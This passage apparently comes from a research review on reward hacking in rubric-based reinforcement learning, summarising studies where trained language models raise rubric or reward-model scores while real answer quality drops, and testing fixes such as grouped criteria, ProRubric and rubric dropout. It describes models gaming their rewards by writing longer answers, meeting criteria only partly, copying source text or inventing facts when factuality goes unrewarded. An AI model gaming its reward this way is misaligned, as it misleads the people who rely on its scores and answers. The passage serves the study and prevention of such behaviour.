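The damage also depended on the subject. In creative and other writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points, and both language models strongly preferred the trained model. The researchers haven't established why, but they suggest that the writing model may have worked new material into the text instead of tacking it on.

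### Mistakes in grading and gaps in the rubric

A model can earn a higher score without improving, either because the rater makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by checking the training rater against three stronger language models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training rater, the reward kept rising after the stronger raters' scores had leveled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as newly met, all three stronger raters rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. With a better training rater, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training raters made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or made a related but different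 point.

The better rater didn't solve the second problem. When the three strong raters used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training had changed the answers as follows:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
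| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or whether the answer avoids a fault made up only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the model met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The researchers didn't train on a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

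Reward models trained on human ratings have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues left out one of their three reward models at a time. Without the relevance reward model, answers became 76% longer, and the share of sentence parts predicted to be free of irrelevance and similar errors fell from 52% to 25%. The language model copied large amounts of text from its source material. Without the factuality reward model, it answered more directly but made up a lot of information. Splitting the feedback made these problems easier to diagnose, but the language model still neglected whatever it wasn't rewarded for.

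### Changing how the scores are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested whether adding up the criterion scores was itself the problem. The researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria worth one point each, and one of them is a reminder to drink water. The reminder always adds one point under a sum, but under grouping it adds points only if the answer also meets the other two criteria. If the answer has independent 10% and 50% chances of meeting those two, the reminder adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 points on average.

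The researchers' full method, ProRubric, also rewrote each group as one description that named a disqualifying fault, such as delaying urgent care. They compared these rewards in medicine:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
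| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Limiting the length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. Asking the automated rater for one overall grade worked about as well as ProRubric, without the need to sort or rewrite the criteria. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' result and suggests that, for automated raters in medicine, a rubric is more useful as a guide to an overall judgment than as a list of separate scores. But in science, where the criteria called for substantial reasoning, a single grade recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

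None of these rewards returned appropriateness to its starting level. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so longer answers can still get higher rewards, and the model trained with it wrote about three times as much as the untrained one. Putting all the criteria into a single group removed that incentive but didn't improve appropriateness further. About two thirds of the time, every answer to a prompt got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from them.

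Training the model to imitate good answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered the model's score on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5. ProRubric left the exam score almost unchanged. The answers came from the same dataset as the rubrics, so the dataset doesn't explain the difference.

### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still added up the criterion scores but ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary is then rewarded less reliably for being "well-organized". All answers in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

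The researchers graded the models during training with both GPT-4o-mini, the training rater, and a stronger language model. Without dropout, the stronger rater's score for medical answers peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. These are the stronger rater's scores for the largest model:

| Test | Peak, no dropout | Late in training, no dropout | Late in training, 50% dropout |
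|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline, but stopping training at the peak would have worked better. The peak is hard to detect because the training reward doesn't show it and the stronger rater costs 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In their main experiments, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger raters' scores.

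Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria in a rubric cover the same thing, independently dropping each one half the time removes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger rater's scores.

Dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in rubrics before training starts. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, instead use overall preferences to identify qualities the rubric omits. They found that some parts of the rubric score fell as the total rose. One of their remedies compares answers on each part separately, and the other adds the omitted qualities. In chat, science and medicine, the second remedy did better than training on a single reward or simply combining several rewards.

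Lv and colleagues train a model to write the whole rubric, using people's overall choices between research reports. The model earns +1 if its criteria rank the report people preferred above the other and −1 if they don't, along with rewards for format and for quality as judged by another language model. An automated rater then uses the criteria to score new reports, and those scores are used to train the model that writes the reports. This substantially improved results on a benchmark of research reports, which language models also grade. The reward is still a weighted average, so training can exploit it as it can other sums.
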